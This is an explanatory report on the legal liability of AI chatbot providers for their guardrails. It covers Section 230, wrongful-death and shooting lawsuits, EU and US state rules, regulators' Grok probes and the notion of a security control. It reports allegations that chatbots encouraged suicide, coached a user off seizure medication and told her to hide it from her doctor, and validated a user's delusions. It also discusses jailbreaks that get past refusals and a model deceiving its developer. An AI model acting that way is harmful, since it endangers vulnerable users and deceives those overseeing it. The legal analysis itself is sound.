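Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars plaintiffs from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why the victim of a defamatory post usually can't sue the social network that carried it. The protection doesn't cover information that the company helped to create, so whether it covers a chatbot's answers depends on who creates them.

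AI companies could argue that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when a false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. It borrows law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before and are still liable for defamation. This reply is persuasive. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, has suggested that courts might treat the model and the prompting user as co-creators, a status without clear precedent. Even that would not obviously restore the company's legal protection for content created by others, since a company that creates something in part loses that protection too.

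The few relevant rulings concern other uses of AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* reports that a federal court in California held in 2024 that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. It also reports that the same court has found that AI tools which rewrite or enhance advertisements may not be protected. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter say platforms may lose protection for AI-written advertising if other courts follow. On this reasoning, an AI system that screens other people's content has a better claim to protection than one that writes its own.

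Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, notes that plaintiffs are bringing many of the first chatbot suits on theories that do not depend on Section 230. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, they target the design of the service, such as its humanlike manner, its memory of past conversations and features meant to keep people talking, rather than any particular sentence the chatbot wrote.

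Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post, in part because the company moderated its message boards. Lawmakers did not want to punish companies for moderating, so they removed that risk and also protected services that block objectionable material in good faith. If Section 230 does not cover a model's own answers, AI providers can't count on those protections, and their filtering of those answers can be used against them, as Prodigy's moderation was.

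### How guardrails could protect the provider

A provider's simplest defence is that its guardrails show reasonable care. It can show a jury that it wrote a policy, trained its model to refuse harmful requests, paid outsiders to attack the model and fixed the flaws they found. Negligence law does not require perfection, so one harmful answer among millions of proper refusals does not prove a breach.

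One ruling on the merits supports this, although it comes from a defamation case. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it can make mistakes and found no proof that the company had been negligent, noting its efforts to reduce errors. But the journalist quickly realised the answer was false, so Walters also had no damage to show. Other defamation plaintiffs have done better. In July 2026 Google failed to get a similar case thrown out, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

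Guardrails should help a provider most when the user deliberately defeats them. Jess Miers, an internet law specialist, told Reason magazine that it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it has reasonable safeguards and the user sets out to get around them. The provider would argue that it was careful and that the user's own choices caused the harm.

That second step is weaker than it looks. A deliberate act breaks the chain of causation most easily when nobody could have expected it, and providers expect jailbreaks, since they pay people to look for them. A plaintiff's lawyer would also quote Anthropic's admission that no model is likely to be fully jailbreak-proof. The provider has a stronger argument if it says that it foresaw the evasion, made it difficult and watched for it. That argument is about whether the provider took care, so it helps less against a strict product liability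 claim.

### How guardrails could expose the provider

A filter for conversations about suicide shows that somebody at the company expected them, so the company will find it hard to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. The documents behind the filter, such as test results and internal disagreements about where to set a threshold, may also show how much the company knew about the filter's failures.

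Monitoring carries a similar risk, because an automated flag or a reviewer's note is evidence of when the company knew about a particular person. A provider that keeps no records avoids creating that evidence, but it loses one of its better defences and can still be liable for what it should have known.

Guardrails added after a death can become evidence too. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to later safety improvements, because that would discourage companies from making them. But California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict product liability. Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts, so juries there might hear about improvements made to ChatGPT after the alleged harm.

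### Suits over self-harm and medical advice

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first of these cases to produce an important ruling. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), she alleged that the company designed and marketed predatory chatbots to minors, and that the chatbots encouraged inappropriate conversations and led to his death. Her case concerned the guardrails the app should have had for a child.

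In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but she let the other claims proceed, including wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that represents families in such suits, reports in *AI Chatbot Lawsuit Clears Key Legal Hurdle in Landmark Case* (2025) that she thought it was too early to decide this. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so her ruling means only that the allegations could amount to a legal claim. The parties settled before anyone tested the allegations, and according to Mondaq, whether the chatbot counts as a product remained undecided.

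Three months after that ruling, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, and say that OpenAI had technology to block conversations and used it for requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm. Their lawyers' account, Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, adds that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages but no meaningful intervention followed. If the parents can prove this, the flags from OpenAI's guardrails will be among their best evidence.

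OpenAI denies responsibility. In its court filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. The evasion argument is hardest to make in a case like this, because a company that offers a chatbot to the general public can foresee that distressed teenagers will use it, and a jury may be reluctant to treat a boy in crisis like a hacker. The defence would be more plausible if OpenAI showed that he had knowingly worked around specific refusals.

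The family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, has taken the argument about unused guardrails further. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes her parents' allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping her seizure medication and told her to hide it from a doctor. The complaint states that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed." The family's lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for model behavior, which makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority.

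The comparison with copyright is rhetorically strong, but it doesn't settle whether the alternative design was reasonable. Checking an answer against a known text is easier than recognising dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, so an overly strict filter would refuse a great many harmless ones. But the family wants a limit on prescription guidance, which is much narrower than a ban on medical topics. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it has since discontinued GPT-4o, the model she used.

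### Suits over violence

The killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are the most serious test of whether monitoring protects a provider. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people there, six of them at a secondary school, and then took her own life. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs dispute what happened between the flag and the closure. Michigan Public (2026) reports the allegation that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled that advice. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for contacting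 the police.

OpenAI accepts that the ban failed. In paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), the company says the shooter got past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning, and that it found her second account only after police released her name. OpenAI therefore detected the problem but failed to enforce the ban. This helps the plaintiffs more than if OpenAI had noticed nothing, because a warning that nobody passed on is much easier to describe to a jury than a missed pattern in millions of conversations.

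OpenAI asked the federal court in November to dismiss all 41 suits. Its arguments, as set out in Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), are mostly about whether the law applies to it. It says that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot, that it is not a licensed psychotherapist with a duty to protect third parties, and that ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a product. It also wants the case moved to British Columbia. A win on the First Amendment argument could end the suits however poor the guardrails were. A ruling that OpenAI had no duty to protect third parties would defeat much of the negligence case, and a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would defeat the product liability claims but not the negligence claims. Moving the case to British Columbia would not decide it for either side.

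The chat logs may help either side. OpenAI relies on them, pointing out that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school and that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three after October 2025. But it also fought to keep them sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release, with narrow redactions for passages such as tactical advice, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, but this was not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

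The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, involve no comparable warning. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT enabled the attack and either "failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, as Field reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). This repeats the causation argument, since facts that anyone can look up may have made no difference.

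OpenAI can say that it didn't know of a threat before the Florida shooting, but it can't say that about Tumbler Ridge. The Florida plaintiffs therefore have to argue that a reasonable provider would have noticed the threat, and they need evidence of what guardrails could have detected in 2025. If courts held providers liable only for threats they had actually found, providers could reduce their legal risk by no longer monitoring for them.

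In a third case, a former technology worker, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His mother's estate is suing OpenAI in state court, and his own estate is suing it in federal court. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, both allege that the chatbot validated his delusion that she was spying on him. The defence that a user misused the product makes some sense against Soelberg's estate, but much less against that of his mother, who, as far as the suits suggest, was only the subject of the conversations.

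### When the safety claims are the problem

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own state's court. The states coordinated the suits, and long passages are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

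A state suing under consumer protection law usually doesn't have to prove that a particular answer caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of an injury suit. It only has to prove that the company misled the public. OpenAI has replied that no system is perfect and has pointed to its protections for teenagers, as Stanciuc reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026). That would be a good answer to a negligence claim, but in a deception case it may raise the question of whether the company's advertising was equally frank about the imperfections.

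Online platforms have defeated claims of this kind by relying on Section 230. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe, although the plaintiffs may try again. OpenAI may find this defence harder to use because its own model writes ChatGPT's answers, whereas other companies make the apps in Google's store.

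Some plaintiffs want courts to impose guardrails. In a separate suit, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A California judge has already issued a small order of this sort. In April 2026 he told OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended for about three weeks while his former girlfriend, who accuses him of using ChatGPT to harass her, sought longer protection (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). Such an order is weak if the man can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows.

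### Where the cases stand

By early December 2026, no court had ruled on the merits of any of the suits over death or injury described here. Judges had decided where the cases would go ahead, who would lead them and what the public could see.

| Suit | Status | Main ruling so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Settled | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss (May 2025) |
| *Raine* and other coordinated suits | Pending in San Francisco state court | Judges coordinated the cases and approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers |
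| Wan | Filed October 2026 | None |
| Soelberg's estate | Pending in federal court | Judge refused to pause it for the state case (April 2026) |
| Tumbler Ridge, 41 suits | OpenAI's motion to dismiss pending; hearing on a move to Canada set for December 17 | Chat logs to become public with redactions (December 2026) |
| Florida State | OpenAI's motion to dismiss the amended claims pending | None on the merits |
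| Eight states | Filed October 2026 | None |

The coordinated group may matter most because one judge will handle many similar claims about the same product. It started with twelve cases in February 2026 (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026) and could take years. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) gives the status of the Soelberg estate's suit, and Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026) gives the status of the Florida State suit.

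Contract terms may protect some providers better than guardrails do. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued xAI in New York, alleging that Grok had generated sexually explicit images of her. xAI then sued her in Texas for breaking its terms of service, which it says determine where she may sue. In October a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss xAI's suit (Clough, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*, 2026). Such terms bind only people who have accepted them, so they would not protect a provider from a lawsuit by a stranger whom a user had harmed.

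### The same harm after a direct request and after hours of evasion

In an invented case, a man uses a chatbot's instructions to set fire to his former partner's house, and she is badly burned and sues the provider. In one version, he told the model what he wanted to do when he asked for the instructions, and it gave them to him. In the other, the model refused him 40 times over four hours and the monitoring system flagged 15 of the exchanges, but he then found a jailbreak that produced the same instructions.

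In the case of the direct request, the provider's guardrails give it almost no defence. Nobody had a legitimate reason to make the request, so refusing it would have put almost no burden on the provider or its users, and a jury could easily find a breach. The provider can't argue that the arsonist evaded its guardrails, because he didn't. If its other models or its competitors' models reliably refuse the same request, the plaintiff can also show a safer alternative design. The provider would have to rely on other arguments, such as that it owed her no duty, that the information was available elsewhere, or that the arsonist alone is responsible. It would at least not have to explain why it ignored an earlier warning, since it had none.

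The provider looks much more careful if the user spent four hours trying to get around its guardrails and the model refused 40 times. It can argue with some justification that someone so determined would have found the instructions elsewhere. The plaintiff would do better to focus on why the user's account was still open after the tenth refusal than on the model's final answer.

Hand's formula helps answer that. Suppose that locking accounts for review after ten such refusals would cost the provider $200,000 a year, including the cost of locking out harmless users by mistake. Suppose also that each year there is a one-in-ten chance of an attack like this one, causing $5 million of harm, and that the rule would prevent it. The rule would then prevent an expected $500,000 of harm a year, more than it costs, so leaving it out was careless. But if three in four of the attackers would carry on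 with a second account or another chatbot, the rule would prevent only $125,000 of harm a year, less than it costs, and leaving it out was not careless. A real court would not have such precise figures, and the parties' experts would dispute the three-in-four estimate.

Who is suing also matters. If the man had burned himself and sued, his efforts to defeat the guardrails would count heavily against him, and in most states a jury could reduce or deny his damages based on his share of the blame. His former partner never used the chatbot, so the provider could use his evasion to shift blame onto him but not onto her.

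On balance, the provider is better off in the second version, as long as it acted sensibly on its own warnings. That may depend on how much time it had. If he set the fire an hour after getting the instructions, a human reviewer would probably not have seen the flags, so they are weak evidence. In Tumbler Ridge, the shooting came about eight months after the first account was closed.

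## What do laws and regulators require of guardrails?

Courts judge a guardrail after someone has been harmed, but legislators and regulators can set requirements in advance. They impose two kinds of duty. A duty of process requires a provider to take reasonable steps, such as testing its guardrails, recording the results and fixing the problems it finds. A provider that does all this has complied even if an attacker still gets through. A duty of result makes the provider responsible if a particular outcome occurs, however careful it was.

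Laws written specifically for advanced AI mostly impose duties of process, which a regulator enforces by examining how a company chose, tested and maintained its guardrails. Duties of result, which concern whether the guardrails worked, come mainly from more general laws on defective products and illegal images. If a guardrail stopped 999 of 1,000 attempts to get instructions for a weapon, a court applying a duty of result would examine the one attempt that succeeded.

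### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by attacking them in tests, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

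Article 55 doesn't specify how effective a guardrail must be. A provider that never tried to jailbreak its own model would break the rules, but one that found weaknesses and reduced them would probably comply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further, but signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers guardrails. Signatories to that chapter promise safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The code's examples of such pressure include jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. Signatories must also take account of how they release the model, which matters most for open-weight models because users can retrain them at will.

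Signatories must also test how far an attacker could get around their safety measures, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept, leaving room for the possibility that someone will defeat the measures. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, they must not go ahead with the release as planned.

The "sufficiently robust" requirement comes closer to a duty of result than any other AI-specific rule. It concerns how well the guardrail works, so a company can't satisfy it with paperwork alone. But each provider defines acceptable risk for itself, so two signatories could hold their guardrails to very different standards. The EU's AI Office can challenge a definition it thinks too lax. The chapter also covers only systemic risks, mainly weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, loss of control over a model and large-scale manipulation, so it would not normally apply to a teenager's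 conversations about suicide.

Signing the Code gives a provider some protection against the Commission. Under the Act, providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Once the standards exist, providers that follow them will be presumed to comply. Following the Code creates no such presumption, and its text states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. None of this gives a provider a defence against claims by people its model has harmed.

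### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes a duty of result. It applies to products, including software such as AI systems, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer must pay for death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm that a defective product causes, and the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

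Evasion of a guardrail is a weaker defence for the provider under these rules than in an American negligence case. The manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's act contributed to the harm, and the directive's preamble gives the example of an outsider exploiting a security weakness. The product must still be defective, which a court would judge partly by how people could reasonably be expected to use it. The preamble extends this to some kinds of misuse, including the predictable behaviour of children. A guardrail that a distressed 15-year-old gets past by rephrasing a question therefore looks much more defective than one that takes an expert a week to get past.

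Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. Providers will struggle to use it for jailbreaks because they know jailbreaks exist. The defence doesn't cover a known weakness just because nobody knows how to eliminate it.

Under the directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered. A claimant in an injury case could therefore use a provider's breach of the AI Act against it, although courts have not yet decided whether Article 55 is a safety rule of this kind.

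Providers could resist a claim in two ways. First, they could argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer is only information, which the preamble says is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2021 that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. A claimant would reply that the defect is in the software, which lacked a working guardrail, and this seems the better reading for a system that writes its own answers. Second, only individuals can claim, so if an AI-assisted intruder wrecked a hospital's network, the hospital would have to rely on other law.

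### Three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place their main duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as in effect a national standard, since developers will offer the same models in every state.

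| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
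| Safe harbour in injury suits | None | None | None |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it decides whether a model is dangerous, which protective measures it applies, how it reviews whether those measures are adequate and how it uses outsiders to assess them. The state can fine a developer for not publishing a framework, making misleading statements, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework, but the law sets no penalty for a guardrail that fails.

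These duties concern process, and the developer largely writes its own. A company that promised to run a classifier on all biology requests would break the law if it switched the classifier off to save money, but a company that never made the promise could legally run no classifier at all. This gives developers a reason to be cautious about what they promise. Publicity works against that incentive, since readers can compare a thin framework with those of competitors, and a developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

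All three laws also confine the framework to catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The definition excludes the Grok images, the suicides now before the courts, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died. It also excludes the attacks by most of the hackers in the Talos logs, who directed their models step by step. The laws exclude information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, so unlike a refusal rate, they take some account of uplift.

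Jailbreaks alone are not reportable. A critical safety incident must involve actual harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after the theft or loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If a researcher found a universal jailbreak for weapons questions and nobody used it, the developer would have no duty under these provisions to tell the state.

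In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard depends on how safe the model actually is. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the entire text with one modelled on California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version also omits the outside audits in earlier drafts and lowers the fines.

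Her objection identifies the main difficulty with a duty of result. Nobody can build a guardrail that never fails, so banning all failures would in effect ban the release of capable models. If the law banned only "unreasonable" failures, developers would not know what it requires until a court rules. Under the alternative, a state can find a developer fully compliant without learning how long its guardrails withstand an attack. New York may still narrow this gap, because the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write detailed rules.

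The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an independent firm to check every year whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency and framework requirements, including the developer's own framework. The developer can't make the fee depend on the findings and must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. An audit makes a framework harder to ignore but does not raise the standard it sets. If a developer has promised that its guardrails will resist skilled attackers for a given time, the auditor can check that promise. Otherwise, there may be no such figure to check.

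### Does compliance protect a provider from lawsuits?

None of the three state laws offers a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. They also do not create a presumption of reasonable care, which would make a court assume the company was careful until the plaintiff proved otherwise. All three preserve every other legal duty and remedy, so a developer can comply fully and still lose a negligence or product liability case.

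Some provisions that look like safe harbours have narrow effects. California and New York treat a developer as complying with their incident-reporting rules if it meets equivalent federal rules that the state has designated. Illinois does the same for its whole act, provided that the federal rules also require outside audits. In each case, meeting the federal rules counts only as compliance with the state statute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves a large developer's existing ability to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, but courts don't have to accept that argument.

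Victims gain little directly from these laws either. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations, and in all three states only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. Victims can still bring ordinary injury suits, where either side could use the provider's published framework and other safety documents as evidence.

The first substantial version of California's SB 813, in March 2025, offered civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that a state-approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, legislators had reduced the immunity to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) show that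 an amendment in January 2026 removed the presumption as well.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, sets up a scheme for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. By January 1, 2028, the state must work out how to choose them. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" (signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

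Under this wording, a developer can present its audit to a jury but can't use it to end the case, and a plaintiff can raise an audit that went badly. It is also unclear which standards count. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments of August 24 that removed the state's duty to develop minimum safety standards and left only a duty to consider existing standards when choosing auditors.

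A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, they must register with the state before auditing AI controls needed for compliance with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit report must include each deficiency, measures that would reasonably fix it where appropriate, and any material gap in the auditor's access. The law contains no presumption or safe harbour. A report could help a developer that acted on it and hurt one that did not. Auditors must keep the supporting records for at least ten years.

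California describes its two newly enacted AI bills as the country's first standards for third-party audits, according to the state announcement carried in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). The standards apply to auditors, and neither bill specifies what a guardrail has to withstand.

### What regulators did about Grok

When sexualised images generated by Grok spread on X in January 2026, regulators turned to laws on online platforms, data protection and illegal images, which let them act without showing a catastrophic risk.

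The European Commission opened proceedings against X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. One question is whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them. If it didn't, the Commission could find a violation without testing how well X's filters worked. But the Act also requires protective measures to be effective, so the Commission can examine results too. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Ireland's data protection authority opened a separate inquiry in February into the use of people's personal data to make the images.

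In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering illegal content, and Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. However, the Act does not cover every kind of chatbot, and Ofcom acknowledged that this limited what it could do about images that people made privately with Grok outside X. X's January restrictions did not cover those images either. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began investigating X and xAI in February.

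California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on January 14. Two days later he sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that the company stop producing and distributing sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. California law prohibits the images themselves, so a company can't satisfy the demand by describing its testing programme.

At the end of February 2026, all of these cases were still investigations, with no finding that X or xAI had broken the law. The Commission took two years from opening proceedings to issue its first fine against X under the Digital Services Act, €120 million in December 2025 for unrelated breaches. X changed Grok much faster, announcing its ban on revealing images of real people within days of Ofcom's and Bonta's first moves. Public anger and threats to block the service were also building, so the change can't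 be attributed to the investigations alone. Still, the episode suggests that the prospect of enforcement can lead a provider to improve a guardrail long before a regulator reaches a decision, at least when the provider can already block the requests.

### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against AI companies without an AI-specific law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The orders were part of a study, which does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. A year later, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation on September 30. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation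 had been under way for weeks.

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A deception case would resemble the eight states' suits against OpenAI over its safety claims. An unfairness case does not depend on what the company advertised. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

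This test weighs costs against harms, so it is closer to requiring reasonable precautions than to requiring that they succeed. The FTC has already applied it to a company attacked by criminals. After hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel chain three times in 2008 and 2009, the FTC sued the company for poor security, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the agency had the authority to do so even though hackers had caused the damage. The FTC could similarly argue that a provider is responsible for weak guardrails even when a determined attacker defeats them.

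In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data security programme, because the order never identified what the company had to do or stop doing. An order on guardrails would face the same objection unless it named particular measures, such as blocking a category of request or closing accounts after repeated violations. Such an order would be more concrete than anything in the three state laws.

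## What would make a guardrail a security control?

Judges and regulators ask whether a provider took enough care, while security teams ask whether they can rely on a guardrail when planning their defenses. Practitioners who say that guardrails fail as security controls think they can't. Whether they are right depends partly on what "security control" means. Broadly, it means any safeguard that reduces a security risk, even one that sometimes fails. Many practitioners seem to mean something stricter, a barrier that nobody can cross without permission.

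### The broad sense: safeguards that reduce risk

The usual reference for the broad sense of "security control" is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must apply it to their computer systems, except national security systems, and many companies use it voluntarily. NIST issued a minor update in August 2025.

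The catalogue defines security controls as safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, and that manage security risk. They keep information from people who shouldn't see it, prevent unauthorised changes and keep the system working. Countermeasures are measures that "reduce the vulnerability of a system". The *security control* entry in NIST's online glossary lists eight definitions, the loosest of which is "A protection measure for a system."

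None of these definitions requires a control to stop every attack. The catalogue's glossary defines a control's effectiveness by whether it helps reduce risk. Elsewhere, the catalogue describes an effective control as one that works as intended and produces the desired outcome. An organisation therefore has to decide what outcome it wants from a control and then check that the control produces it.

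Many of the listed controls only detect an attack or slow it down. An organisation can plant false email addresses in a database, so that a message to one of them reveals a theft. It can also limit how often a user queries a database, which slows copying of the contents. Providers' account monitoring and log review serve similar purposes. Every guardrail described so far is therefore a type of measure that could qualify as a security control.

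NIST also separates the strength of a control from assurance, the grounds for confidence that it works. A safety classifier may be strong even if nobody outside the provider has good grounds to believe it is.

### The strict sense: boundaries and reference monitors

Microsoft uses the stricter idea to decide which reported flaws in Windows it will fix. Its servicing criteria define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. They list ten boundaries, including the one between two virtual machines on the same computer, and nothing else counts as a boundary by default. Microsoft intends to fix a flaw if it violates the goal of a boundary and is severe enough.

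Microsoft makes the same commitment for some security features, such as disk encryption, whose design it expects to have no built-in limitations. It makes no such commitment for 16 others, which it calls defence-in-depth features because their design may keep them from fully stopping a threat. These include User Account Control, which asks an administrator to approve system-wide changes, and AppLocker, which blocks unauthorised programs. Microsoft reasons that getting past one of these features poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also break a boundary or use another technique, such as tricking someone. It still keeps improving many of them.

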